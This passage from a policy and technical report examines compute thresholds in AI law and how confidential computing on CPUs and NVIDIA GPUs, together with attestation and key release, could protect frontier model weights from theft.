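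Counting the parent's compute towards every descendant would close this gap, but it would also cover a tiny model trained only to sort emails. A better solution is to let the regulator designate a distilled model if tests show it is dangerous. The AI Act allows something similar. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the regulated class if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

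Finally, a developer can divide the work between providers. If it performs 6 × 10^25 FLOP with one company and 5 × 10^25 with another, the model exceeds 10^26 but neither provider has hosted that much. Only the developer knows the total. It should have to declare the model's full history to each provider it uses, and the rule should add together the work of companies under common ownership. (Finding jobs that a developer has not declared is a separate problem, which depends on evidence from providers, chips and power use.)

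### Thresholds in law and proposals

Under the European Union's *AI Act*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which places it in the class of models with "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their compute in advance, the notification can come before training starts. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in the class, but its obligations continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption.

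The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is only an indication that a model is "general-purpose". It applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, because it can do just one narrow task.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

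In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations for AI models, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered clusters in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and network links above 100 gigabits per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have made the reporting regular and raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including its instruction to write these rules.

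States have since adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53 applies at 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally combined 10^26 operations with computing costs above $100 million, but the final version uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that New York now uses California's revenue figure to identify large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the governor signed the amendments in March 2026 and that the state's financial regulator will write the detailed rules.

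Illinois followed on 6 July, when its governor signed SB 315 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law also uses a threshold of 10^26. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

The revenue test would be a mistake in a security rule because revenue is a better guide to whether a company can afford to comply than to whether its model needs protection. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and fall into the lighter category, although theft of its weights would be just as harmful.

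Two proposals depart from these numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence for now, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22. The example cluster reaches 10^24 FLOP in under three days. Senator Mark Warner's bill has no compute figure. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) says the bill would require a public register of frontier models and pre-release testing led by the National Security Agency (NSA).

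| Law or proposal | Threshold | Duty | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP in total training | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, maintain cybersecurity | In application since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Non-binding interpretation of the Act |
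| Commission guidelines, modified models | More than a third of the original's training FLOP | The modifier takes on a provider's duties | Non-binding interpretation of the Act |
| US Order 14110, models | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Report training plans, security of the weights and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second, with fast links in one data centre | Report the cluster's location and computing power | Revoked in January 2025 |
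| US Commerce proposal | More than 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Quarterly notices and answers to the department's questions | Proposal from 2024; the order behind it is revoked |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Publish transparency reports and report serious incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | Law |
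| New York RAISE Act | California's definition | Transparency and safety duties close to California's | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish safety practices and report incidents; large developers also undergo yearly audits | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring above the lower figure, a ban above the higher | Proposal |
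| Warner's Secure AI Development Act | Capability, with no fixed compute figure | Give the NSA access at least 21 days before release; register the model | Bill in the Senate |

Some of these laws also require developers to address the security of their weights, which matters when deciding where to put a confidential computing requirement. But the thresholds mostly serve to identify models that deserve attention. Nobody chose 10^25 or 10^26 by estimating how much harm a stolen model would do and comparing that with the cost of protecting it.

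### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Critics of fixed thresholds point out that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which is an improvement of roughly 2.5 times each year. If that rate continued, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years, and a threshold at 10^26 would no longer cover it.

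More recent work suggests that the rate depends on the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements and searched the literature for others. They could attribute less than a 100-fold gain over those years to improvements that help about equally at any scale. They traced most of the rest to changes that help more as the run gets larger, especially the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A 100-fold gain is about 1.5 times a year, which would stretch the two and a half years to between five and six. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small developers catch up more slowly than the headline figure suggests, and a fixed threshold lasts longer. But these rates are past averages, and one new technique could change the pace.

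The opposite complaint is that the thresholds are too low. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in the coming months. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the year's plans. But when Bertuzzi wrote, the Commission had not committed to a change, despite requests from experts and governments.

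The same threshold can be too high for one purpose and too low for another. If the aim is to regulate the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as companies build larger ones. The EU defines its class of models by comparison with the leading ones. If the aim is to keep a particular capability away from criminals or hostile states, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold.

A security rule has the second aim, because a model that can help design a weapon does not become safer when a stronger model appears. However, once anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing the older one, and its developer can reasonably ask to be released from the rule.

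Even at a given moment, training compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Pistillo and colleagues accept that it doesn't track every risk or show precisely how harmful a model may be. A small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller or less advanced models might pose catastrophic risks in future. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without adding to its training compute, by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

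Pistillo and colleagues reply that a threshold should be a first filter that triggers closer examination, and should come with a process for updating it. Such a filter is easy to apply and spares most universities and small companies any further work. This argument is persuasive for reporting and testing duties, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold loses only some time.

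The reply is weaker for confidential computing, where crossing the threshold immediately triggers an expensive engineering requirement and a dangerous model below it gets no protection. The filter therefore needs a way to exempt harmless models above the threshold and cover dangerous ones below it. Revising the threshold regularly helps with gradual drift, but would not catch a single small model that turned out to be unusually dangerous.

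Capability tests could correct the compute threshold but would be a poor replacement for it. The confidential computing requirement has to apply from the first day of training, so even a rough compute estimate is more useful than an accurate test a year later. Warner's bill would give the NSA access only shortly before release, when the weights may have been on the developer's servers for months. It would also require developers to make the weights available for testing, which could create another copy to protect. King & Spalding note that the bill has no procedure for settling disagreements over test results.

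### A design for a security duty

The best way to protect weights is to base the threshold on the model's total training compute and then apply the duty to every copy of the model. Before a large run, the developer estimates the total compute it plans to use, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the top of the estimate's error range exceeds the threshold, the developer does the run in a secure computing mode from the start. The duty could begin later, since the weights are worth little in the first days, but switching a 10,000-GPU run to a different mode partway through would be disruptive.

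10^26 operations is a sensible initial threshold. Three states already use it, so the largest developers have to calculate whether they reach it anyway, and it limits the cost of an immature technology to a small number of companies. A threshold of 10^25 would give more protection, but the example cluster reaches it in a month, and the number of models above it is growing quickly. The argument for the lower threshold will get stronger if the secure mode becomes cheap and routine.

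The regulator would also need to be able to designate models below 10^26 that tests show to be dangerous, including distilled ones, and to release models that no longer need protection. Weights that the developer has published should be exempt from the start, since protecting them from theft would serve no purpose. An annual review could adjust the threshold using the most recent evidence on efficiency and on what models just below the threshold can do.

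Accelerator-hours are a secondary measure. When a customer's bookings reach about 7 million hours on GPUs like those in the example, enough for 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, the provider could be required to ask whether the work involves a covered model. The provider would keep the answer as a signed declaration, making it harder for a developer to claim later that it had lost count of its compute. The answer would not automatically turn on the secure mode, because many large jobs are harmless.

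This design is much less suitable for the other aims. Patients' questions to a small medical model are as private as questions to a large one, so a privacy rule should depend on the sensitivity of the data. If the aim is to prove what a developer ran, the regulator will also care about jobs just below the threshold, because a developer avoiding the rule would try to keep its jobs there.

A rule meant to prevent weight theft applies to few models but many machines, because the same weights must stay protected both on a training cluster of 10,000 or more GPUs and on a single eight-GPU server. The hardware therefore has to support a secure mode at both sizes.

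## Choosing hardware that can run a large workload in a secure mode

A GPU's secure mode is of little use unless the CPU beside it has one too. The CPU reads the weights from storage, decrypts them and passes them to the GPU, so an attacker who can read the CPU's memory doesn't need to attack the GPU. NVIDIA therefore requires a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV to run its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs confidentially, and recommends SEV-SNP, the stronger version of SEV.

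### How the CPU keeps the hypervisor out

SEV-SNP and TDX both encrypt each confidential virtual machine's memory under a separate key, so the hypervisor cannot read it. Encryption alone does not prevent tampering, because the hypervisor still manages the physical memory. It divides the memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and decides which page holds which part of each virtual machine's data. If one page lists the people who may download a model and the developer removes a name, a hostile hypervisor that had saved the old encrypted page could put it back. That would restore the person's access, even though the hypervisor could not read the list.

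AMD's original SEV was vulnerable to this kind of attack. SEV-SNP adds a table that records, for each page of memory, which virtual machine owns it and the address that machine uses for it. The CPU blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page it does not own. If the hypervisor substitutes a different page, the address no longer matches and the virtual machine gets an error instead of false data. A rule should therefore name SEV-SNP, since an operator could satisfy a clause that mentions only "SEV" with the older version.

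Intel's TDX does this job with a small program called the TDX module, which Intel signs and which runs in a part of the CPU that the hypervisor cannot enter. The hypervisor must go through the module to add a page to a protected virtual machine or remove one, and the module records which virtual machine owns each page. AMD does more of this work in the chip itself and in the firmware of a small security processor. A rule could accept either design, but each adds vendor code to the trusted computing base, and a flaw in that code could expose every virtual machine on the server.

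The hypervisor still starts and stops the virtual machine, decides when it gets processor time, and supplies its disk and network connection. It can also see how much data goes in and out, and when. The virtual machine has to treat any data from outside as possibly forged, including files it wrote to the disk earlier.

A virtual machine that encrypted all of its memory could not exchange data with any device, so both designs let it mark some pages as shared. The host can read and write these pages freely, and data moving to or from an H100 passes through them.

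### Following a block of weights into an H100

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 70 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100.

Before any weights move, NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties can derive the same key even though an eavesdropper sees every message between them. The developer's software then checks the GPU's attestation. After that, each block of weights takes the following route:

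1. The virtual machine decrypts the block in its own protected memory.
2. The driver encrypts the block again with the key it shares with the GPU, and places it in a "bounce buffer", a staging area in the shared pages.
3. The GPU's copy engine fetches the encrypted block over PCIe, the connection between a CPU and its devices.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it, and writes it to a protected region of the GPU's memory.
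5. The GPU computes with the decrypted weights. Results return to the virtual machine by the same route in reverse.

The host can read the bounce buffer, but the buffer holds only encrypted data. NVIDIA uses AES-GCM, an encryption method that also gives each message a tag that only someone with the key can produce. If the host changes a single bit in the buffer, the tag no longer matches and the transfer fails.

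The method also needs a new 96-bit number for each message, so that identical blocks of weights look different once encrypted. The driver and the GPU each keep a count of these numbers. An attacker who records a valid message and resends it will fail, because the receiver's count has advanced. The host can still wipe the buffer, which interrupts the job but reveals nothing.

Once the weights are on the H100, access control protects them, not encryption. The chip blocks the host from reading the protected region and closes several other routes of access. One is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians manage a server remotely and normally gives them access to nearly everything in it. In secure mode, the controller can read only basic information about the card's health. Secure mode also turns off JTAG, a port that engineers use for debugging.

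The H100 does not keep weights encrypted in its memory, although a reader could easily conclude that it does from NVIDIA's white paper, which refers to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". This matters mainly if an attacker has physical access to the card, since a remote intruder has no route to that memory either way. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't just clip a probe to the wires between them, but anyone who managed to open the package and read the memory would find decrypted weights. NVIDIA aims to stop basic physical attacks, such as using a device to intercept traffic on the PCIe connection, but explicitly excludes sophisticated ones. A drafter who adopts RAND's SL4 condition on physical protection should ask the vendor specifically how GPU memory is protected.

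The hardware destroys the keys when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. The driver's normal shutdown procedure also clears the GPU before the provider rents it to someone else.

### The modes, and which ones a rule should accept

An operator can put a Hopper GPU into one of four settings.

| Setting | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Only the ordinary separation between customers | The host can read the weights and data |
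| On (CC-On) | Traffic between CPU and GPU, and access to GPU memory | The host can stop the job and observe its timing |
| Developer (CC-DevTools) | The same traffic, with the same encryption | Performance counters remain readable, and can reveal what the GPU is doing |
| Protected PCIe | Traffic between the CPU and eight GPUs, all assigned to one virtual machine | Traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted |

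Engineers speed up their programs by reading counters that record how busy each part of the GPU is. CC-On disables these counters because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is computing. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, CC-On also blocks profiling tools such as Nsight Systems. An engineer who needs those tools can switch to the developer setting, which keeps the encryption but restores the counters.

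An operator running hardware in the developer setting could truthfully tell a regulator that confidential computing is enabled. The rule should therefore list the settings it accepts and leave this one out. Developers can still tune their programs in the developer setting, as long as they load random numbers in place of the real weights.

Protected PCIe is harder to judge. CC-On allows only one Hopper GPU per virtual machine, which rules out any model too large for one GPU. Protected PCIe puts all eight of a server's GPUs and the four switches that connect them in one virtual machine. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection between GPUs, and NVIDIA says it left out NVLink encryption to improve performance.

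Under Protected PCIe, host software cannot reach the GPUs or the switches. This is a reasonable defence against remote intruders, so a rule aimed only at them can accept it. However, someone with the right equipment and unsupervised physical access to the server could in principle read the NVLink traffic, which carries the model's intermediate results and sometimes its weights. A rule meant to protect against states, or against an operator who owns the building, should therefore not accept Protected PCIe.

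### One server with eight GPUs

Several Hopper GPUs can share a confidential workload through Protected PCIe. Accounts published in 2026 disagree about multi-GPU support, and most of the confusion is about Blackwell, the next generation, because NVIDIA described the feature before its drivers supported it.

NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper describes up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, with encrypted NVLink traffic. But NVIDIA's release notes for the 580 driver series listed general availability for only one B200 per virtual machine. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. Someone replied that support would come in an upcoming release, and a user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were working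 with the 590 driver.

NVIDIA's current documentation is consistent with that user's account. *Supported Platforms* lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use, and *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, from July 2026, gives a limit of eight GPUs for servers built on the B200 or the newer B300. So with a recent enough driver, an eight-GPU Blackwell server can run a confidential workload with its internal traffic encrypted, although the 580 release notes alone suggest that it can't.

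Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in dedicated hardware, at close to the link's full speed. It also supports two industry standards that together replace the bounce buffer, the staging area through which the driver otherwise has to copy everything. IDE encrypts the PCIe link, and TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine admit a device into its trusted area after checking it, so the GPU can read the virtual machine's memory directly.

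This direct route works only if the CPU, and any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU, also support it. The white paper still described it as a future feature, and NVIDIA's July 2026 article still lists slower encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU as a drawback of the secure mode. There is no strong reason for a rule to require the direct route, because the bounce buffer also keeps the data confidential and TDISP mainly adds speed.

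*Supported Platforms* also limits support to particular combinations of hardware and software. It covers confidential containers, which run each packaged program inside its own small protected virtual machine. The page names two generations of AMD CPUs and two of Intel's, one release of the Ubuntu operating system, and minimum versions for the software on top. A rule that copied such a list would be out of date within months. A better rule would require a combination that the vendor currently supports and make the operator record which one it used.

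According to the same documentation, an operator must put every GPU on a host in the secure mode and assign them all to one virtual machine. A provider therefore can't rent out four protected GPUs and four ordinary ones from the same server, and would have to set aside whole servers for covered workloads. This is inconvenient for the provider, but it makes inspection easier because an inspector can treat each server as either in the secure mode or out of it.

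### One rack with 72 GPUs

Eight GPUs are enough to run many large models, but for the largest ones, companies increasingly rent whole racks. NVIDIA's NVL72 systems connect 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs with NVLink, so each system behaves somewhat like one very large server. The Grace Blackwell NVL72 came first, and the Vera Rubin NVL72 is its successor.

NVIDIA claims that the Vera Rubin rack has a single security domain covering every chip and the connections between them. VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale platform to offer this. The hardware is no longer scarce. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* reports that an NVIDIA executive put production at more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. That comes to at least 72,000 GPUs. The same executive named Amazon and Google Cloud among the companies already using the racks in production, though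 they may not have turned on the secure mode.

NVIDIA extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks in October 2026, and also to eight-GPU Rubin servers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The article also reports that Google Cloud was adding support on its A4X Max machines, which use the B300 version of the rack. In April 2026, NVIDIA named OpenAI as a user of A4X Max for ChatGPT inference and Thinking Machines Lab as a user for training, but did not describe either job as confidential.

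After the October announcement, a buyer still has to find out how much of a Grace Blackwell rack a single protected workload can span, since Sina's report gives no figure. The buyer also has to find out what protects the CPU's memory, because Grace is built on the Arm architecture, so neither SEV-SNP nor TDX applies to it.

On the same day, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, a new way of using its secure mode. The developer rents the whole machine and runs its own operating system directly on the hardware, without a hypervisor from the provider. According to Sina, hardware isolation, attestation and access controls protect the model, and the developer manages the software itself. NVIDIA presents this as a way for AI laboratories to keep the provider outside the trusted boundary.

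Bare metal is a sensible arrangement for preventing theft by the provider, and a rule that recognised only confidential virtual machines would exclude it for no good reason. But it adds a full operating system to the trusted computing base and puts the developer's own administrators in charge of that system. This makes it much less suitable for a rule meant to prove to a regulator what a developer ran, because the developer is the party under suspicion. A drafter with that aim should accept bare metal only if the regulator can check the operating system too.

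### A training run across a cluster

The training example used so far needs 10,000 GPUs, which means 1,250 eight-GPU servers or 139 racks of 72 GPUs. Switching on the secure mode in every server or rack protects the data inside each one, but a training run constantly moves data between them.

The example run trains a trillion-parameter model on 16.7 trillion tokens in about 289 days. If each training step processes 16.7 million tokens, the run takes a million steps of 25 seconds each. After each step, the machines have to combine their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. A full set of gradients takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so at least that much sensitive data crosses the cluster's network every 25 seconds. Many training methods also send pieces of the weights across it.

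NVIDIA's protection for confidential containers does not cover this traffic. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* places network connections between applications outside the trust boundary and leaves the applications to set up their own secure channels. The developer therefore has to encrypt the traffic inside the TEE before it reaches the network.

Encrypting traffic between GPU servers is harder than encrypting a website's traffic. In an ordinary cluster, network cards copy data straight out of GPU memory, because a detour through the CPU would slow the run. But a network card normally belongs to the host, so the barrier that blocks the host from the GPU's memory also blocks the card. The data must then pass through the CPU's virtual machine, which encrypts it for the network, and the receiving server reverses these steps. TDISP could in principle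 avoid this detour by letting a virtual machine admit a network card to its trusted area, just as it admits a GPU, but the card would need to support the standard and pass its own checks.

The servers also need to verify one another's identity. Checking them pair by pair would mean covering 780,625 pairs for 1,250 servers, so a developer would want a central service to check each server and give it a key for the group. Servers break down during long runs, and each replacement has to pass the same check before it joins. Otherwise, an attacker can wait for a failure and add their own machine to the group.

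A run also saves checkpoints, which are copies of its state that let it restart after a failure. These are at least as valuable to a thief as the finished weights. A common training method stores three 4-byte numbers for each parameter (its value and two running averages), so a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 12 terabytes. The TEE has to encrypt each checkpoint before sending it to storage, with a key that the storage operator never holds. It should also record the checkpoint's version number where the operator can't change it. Otherwise the operator could return last month's checkpoint in place of yesterday's, as the hypervisor did with an old page in the earlier example.

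Training data needs protection against tampering even when it isn't secret, because someone who can alter it can plant a backdoor in the model. Crash reports and debugging logs also need attention, because a program that fails often writes part of its memory, which may include weights, to a file for an engineer to examine.

None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, because engineers already know how to encrypt network traffic and files. On a single server, most of the protection comes with the product, but NVIDIA's published guarantees don't extend beyond the rack. To protect a large workload, each developer would have to put the pieces together itself and keep them working at full scale for months.

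### Accelerators from other companies

A rule would also affect suppliers other than NVIDIA. elsiejang1 argues that a developer is only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre it uses. A company gains very little by protecting its weights on Blackwell GPUs if it then copies them to an unprotected chip elsewhere.

The table below gives the position in late 2026. Public documentation is much fuller for NVIDIA's chips than for the rest.

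| Accelerator | What it offers | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 and earlier | No complete secure mode | Needs a fallback |
| NVIDIA H100, H200 | One GPU per virtual machine, or eight together in Protected PCIe | NVLink traffic is unencrypted in the eight-GPU setting |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | One GPU per virtual machine | Too little memory for the largest models |
| NVIDIA B200, B300 servers | Up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink | Needs a recent driver; the container documentation lists only the B200 |
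| NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Rack support, announced October 2026 | Ask how far one protected workload extends and what protects CPU memory |
| NVIDIA Rubin NVL8 servers | Eight-GPU support, announced October 2026 | Very new |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one security domain, on NVIDIA's account | Ask for the supported software combination in writing |
| AMD Instinct | SEV-SNP on the AMD CPU beside it | Treat the GPU as unprotected unless AMD can attest that exact model |
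| Google TPU | Enclaves for Google's own Private AI Compute service, announced in 2025 | A customer who rents TPUs should not assume the same protection |
| AWS Trainium | Amazon's Nitro system, which it designed to keep its own staff out; in 2024 Amazon announced plans for an encrypted path to Trainium2 | Confirm what Amazon has delivered for each chip generation |

AMD's entry is easy to misread because a server advertised with SEV-SNP and eight Instinct GPUs may protect the model weights only until they leave the CPU.

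The cloud providers that run TPUs and Trainium chips also design them, whereas an NVIDIA GPU in Google's data centre comes from a separate company. Even with a flawless TPU enclave, the customer would be relying on Google's own signature to show that Google cannot read the data. The enclave would still help protect the data from outside intruders and most of Google's employees, but it could not protect the customer from Google as a company. A rule meant to address that risk would have to require some outside check on the chip's design and signing keys.

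A strict rule that only one vendor's chips could meet would also give that vendor a large commercial advantage, and developers such as Anthropic currently depend on several suppliers. This is a reason to write the rule around the required protection instead of specific products. It is a weaker reason to accept chips that lack the protection, because weights on those chips remain easy to steal.

### The fallback for chips without a TEE

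A developer with an unprotected accelerator can still use the TEE on the CPU. In this arrangement, called bridging, a confidential virtual machine passes attestation, receives the key and decrypts the weights. It then sends them to the accelerator, which does the heavy arithmetic.

Model weights are exposed when the virtual machine transfers them to an ordinary accelerator. An H100 can fetch encrypted data from the bounce buffer and decrypt it in hardware. An ordinary accelerator lacks that hardware and cannot reach the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine has to put unencrypted weights in the shared pages. The host can read both those pages and the accelerator's memory.

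The developer can try to secure the host by removing remote logins and administrators' tools, allowing only signed software to start, and having a security chip on the motherboard record what was loaded. These steps help considerably against a casual insider. But the protection again depends on the host's own software, so a flaw in its operating system could expose the weights. Someone listening to the PCIe connection could also read them.

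Bridging still has some value because it keeps the weights encrypted in storage and prevents anyone from starting an unapproved program with the real key. A rule could allow it for a fixed period on chips that a developer already owns, if the racks are locked and the host is sealed. But operators should have to report it separately, because a regulator who saw only the CPU's valid attestation would wrongly conclude that the whole workload was protected.

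### Which covered workloads could comply now

Inference is the easiest case, and requiring confidential computing for it is feasible today on recent NVIDIA hardware, with a modest loss of speed in NVIDIA's own tests. An eight-GPU H100 server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, which is too little for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. The 1.5-terabyte server described earlier can hold one, and a Blackwell server of that size can encrypt all the traffic inside it. Companies are starting to rely on this technology for large services. According to NVIDIA, Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, its system for handling AI requests in the cloud, to NVIDIA GPUs at Google Cloud. Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale also support NVIDIA's confidential computing, according to Sina, so a developer would have a choice of providers.

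The memory needed for fine-tuning depends on the method. The methods that need the least freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. They take only slightly more memory than inference and can fit on the same server. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter and needs 16 bytes for each: 12 for the state described above, 2 for a working copy of the weights, and 2 for the gradients.

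At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.1 terabytes and fits on one Blackwell server, but a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes. A Vera Rubin rack has about 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory, which leaves some room for intermediate results. The rack therefore allows full fine-tuning of a very large model inside one security domain. Because rack-scale support is so new, a rule should give developers time to test it before requiring it for this work.

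Reinforcement learning falls between inference and training. The model's attempts at problems are ordinary inference and can run on separate protected servers. But the training machines must keep sending updated weights to all those servers, so the developer needs the same encrypted channels as in a large training run.

Developers cannot yet make frontier training comply just by switching on a vendor's product. The case for protecting a model from the first day of training still holds, but developers would have to build the cluster-wide protection themselves. A drafter could fairly soon require new training runs to use the secure mode on every server or rack that supports it, encrypt checkpoints with keys the provider cannot reach, and have a written plan for protecting the network. The drafter could require encryption of all traffic between machines later, after at least one developer or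 cloud provider has shown publicly that a run across many racks can finish that way. An earlier date could force developers to either halt their largest runs or seek exemptions, which a regulator with little experience of the technology would probably grant.

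## Verifying the hardware and releasing the keys

A secure mode protects a model only if someone checks the server before it can decrypt the weights. ANSSI advises tying decryption to attestation cryptographically, as key release does. Skipping the check then leaves the server with only encrypted weights, whereas a manual check could lapse without anyone noticing.

### From power-on to a signed report

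Suppose a developer rents an eight-GPU Blackwell server with an AMD CPU to run a trillion-parameter model. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, and the CPU hashes the first programs in the virtual machine's memory before any of them run. Each program then hashes the next one before starting it, a process called measured boot. For example, the start-up firmware hashes the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel's first program hashes the software that loads the model.

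On Intel's TDX, the CPU keeps the results in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Each addition follows the same rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next program))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value changes if anyone alters a program or the order in which the programs start. A malicious program that starts late can't erase its entry, because it would have to find an input that produces a particular hash. AMD's SEV-SNP takes a single measurement at launch, so developers usually put the expected hashes of the kernel and its settings into the first pages of memory, where that measurement covers them.

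A rule should distinguish measured boot from secure boot. Secure boot refuses to start any program that lacks an approved signature, but it lets a malicious driver run if the driver has a valid one. Wisehart (2026) points out in *Remote Attestation* that measured boot also lets the driver run but records its hash, so a remote verifier can still detect it.

The verifier in this example is a key service, a program that holds the decryption key on a machine the developer controls. It sends the virtual machine a new random number. The virtual machine creates a new public and private key, then gives the CPU a hash of the random number and public key together. The CPU writes and signs a report containing this hash, the start-up measurement, the firmware version, the chip's identifier and whether the host can debug the virtual machine. An attacker can't reuse an old report because it would contain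 the wrong hash.

The CPU's report does not cover the GPUs, which have their own firmware and keys. A program in the virtual machine therefore challenges each of the eight GPUs and collects their signed reports. It must also check that each report comes from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted connection. Otherwise the host could pass along a report from a properly configured GPU in another building.

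The program can forward these reports to the key service or check them itself. Gloria Z describes a design by Tinfoil, a private AI inference provider, in which the virtual machine's first program checks the GPUs and adds the results to the report that the CPU signs. The key service then has less to do, but it has to trust that program, so the start-up measurement must cover the program.

Finally, the key service checks the signatures. AMD certifies the CPU's signing key, and further AMD certificates lead back to a root certificate that the key service already has. The GPUs' certificates lead to NVIDIA's root in the same way.

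### A sample acceptance policy

Valid signatures show that the chips are genuine, but a genuine chip can run any program. The developer therefore needs an acceptance policy, a list of conditions that every report must meet. The example below uses invented hashes and version numbers.

| Check | Policy | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Matches a number sent in the last 60 seconds | Matches | Matches |
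| CPU certificate | Leads to AMD's root; AMD has not revoked it | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up measurement | 7c1e… or b40a… | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Debugging by the host | Off | Off | Off |
| CPU firmware | Version 24 or later, in the report and the certificate | 25 in both | 25 in the report, 21 in the certificate |
| Machine | On the developer's list of rented servers | Listed | Listed |
| GPU reports | Eight, each fresh and leading to NVIDIA's root | Eight | Eight |
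| GPU setting | Secure mode on, developer setting off | As required | Developer setting on |
| GPU firmware | Version 12 or later | 12 | 12 |
| Decision | Release the key only if every check passes | Release | Refuse |

Report B comes from genuine chips running the approved program, but it fails two checks. The developer setting leaves performance counters readable. The mismatch in the CPU's firmware version is more serious because it suggests that the CPU is reporting old firmware as new.

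AMD's chips sign their attestation reports with a key derived from the firmware version and a secret in the chip. Compromised old firmware can write any version number in the report, but AMD's certificate for the key gives the real version. WhatsApp's system for AI features originally trusted the number in the report, according to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) by Trail of Bits, the security firm that audited the system. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, now checks the certificate.

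The minimum version matters because a flaw in the hardware or firmware can let the host forge the report, as ETH Zurich researchers did on AMD chips (Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). Raising the minimum doesn't affect servers that already have the weights in memory, so the developer should also set a deadline for those servers to restart and pass the new policy.

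### The confidential inference design

Once a report passes, the key service can release the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out the exchange in their reference design for confidential inference:

1. The key service holds the key that decrypts the weights.
2. The program in the TEE opens an encrypted connection to the key service through software on the host.
3. The program sends its attestation, which contains the new public key.
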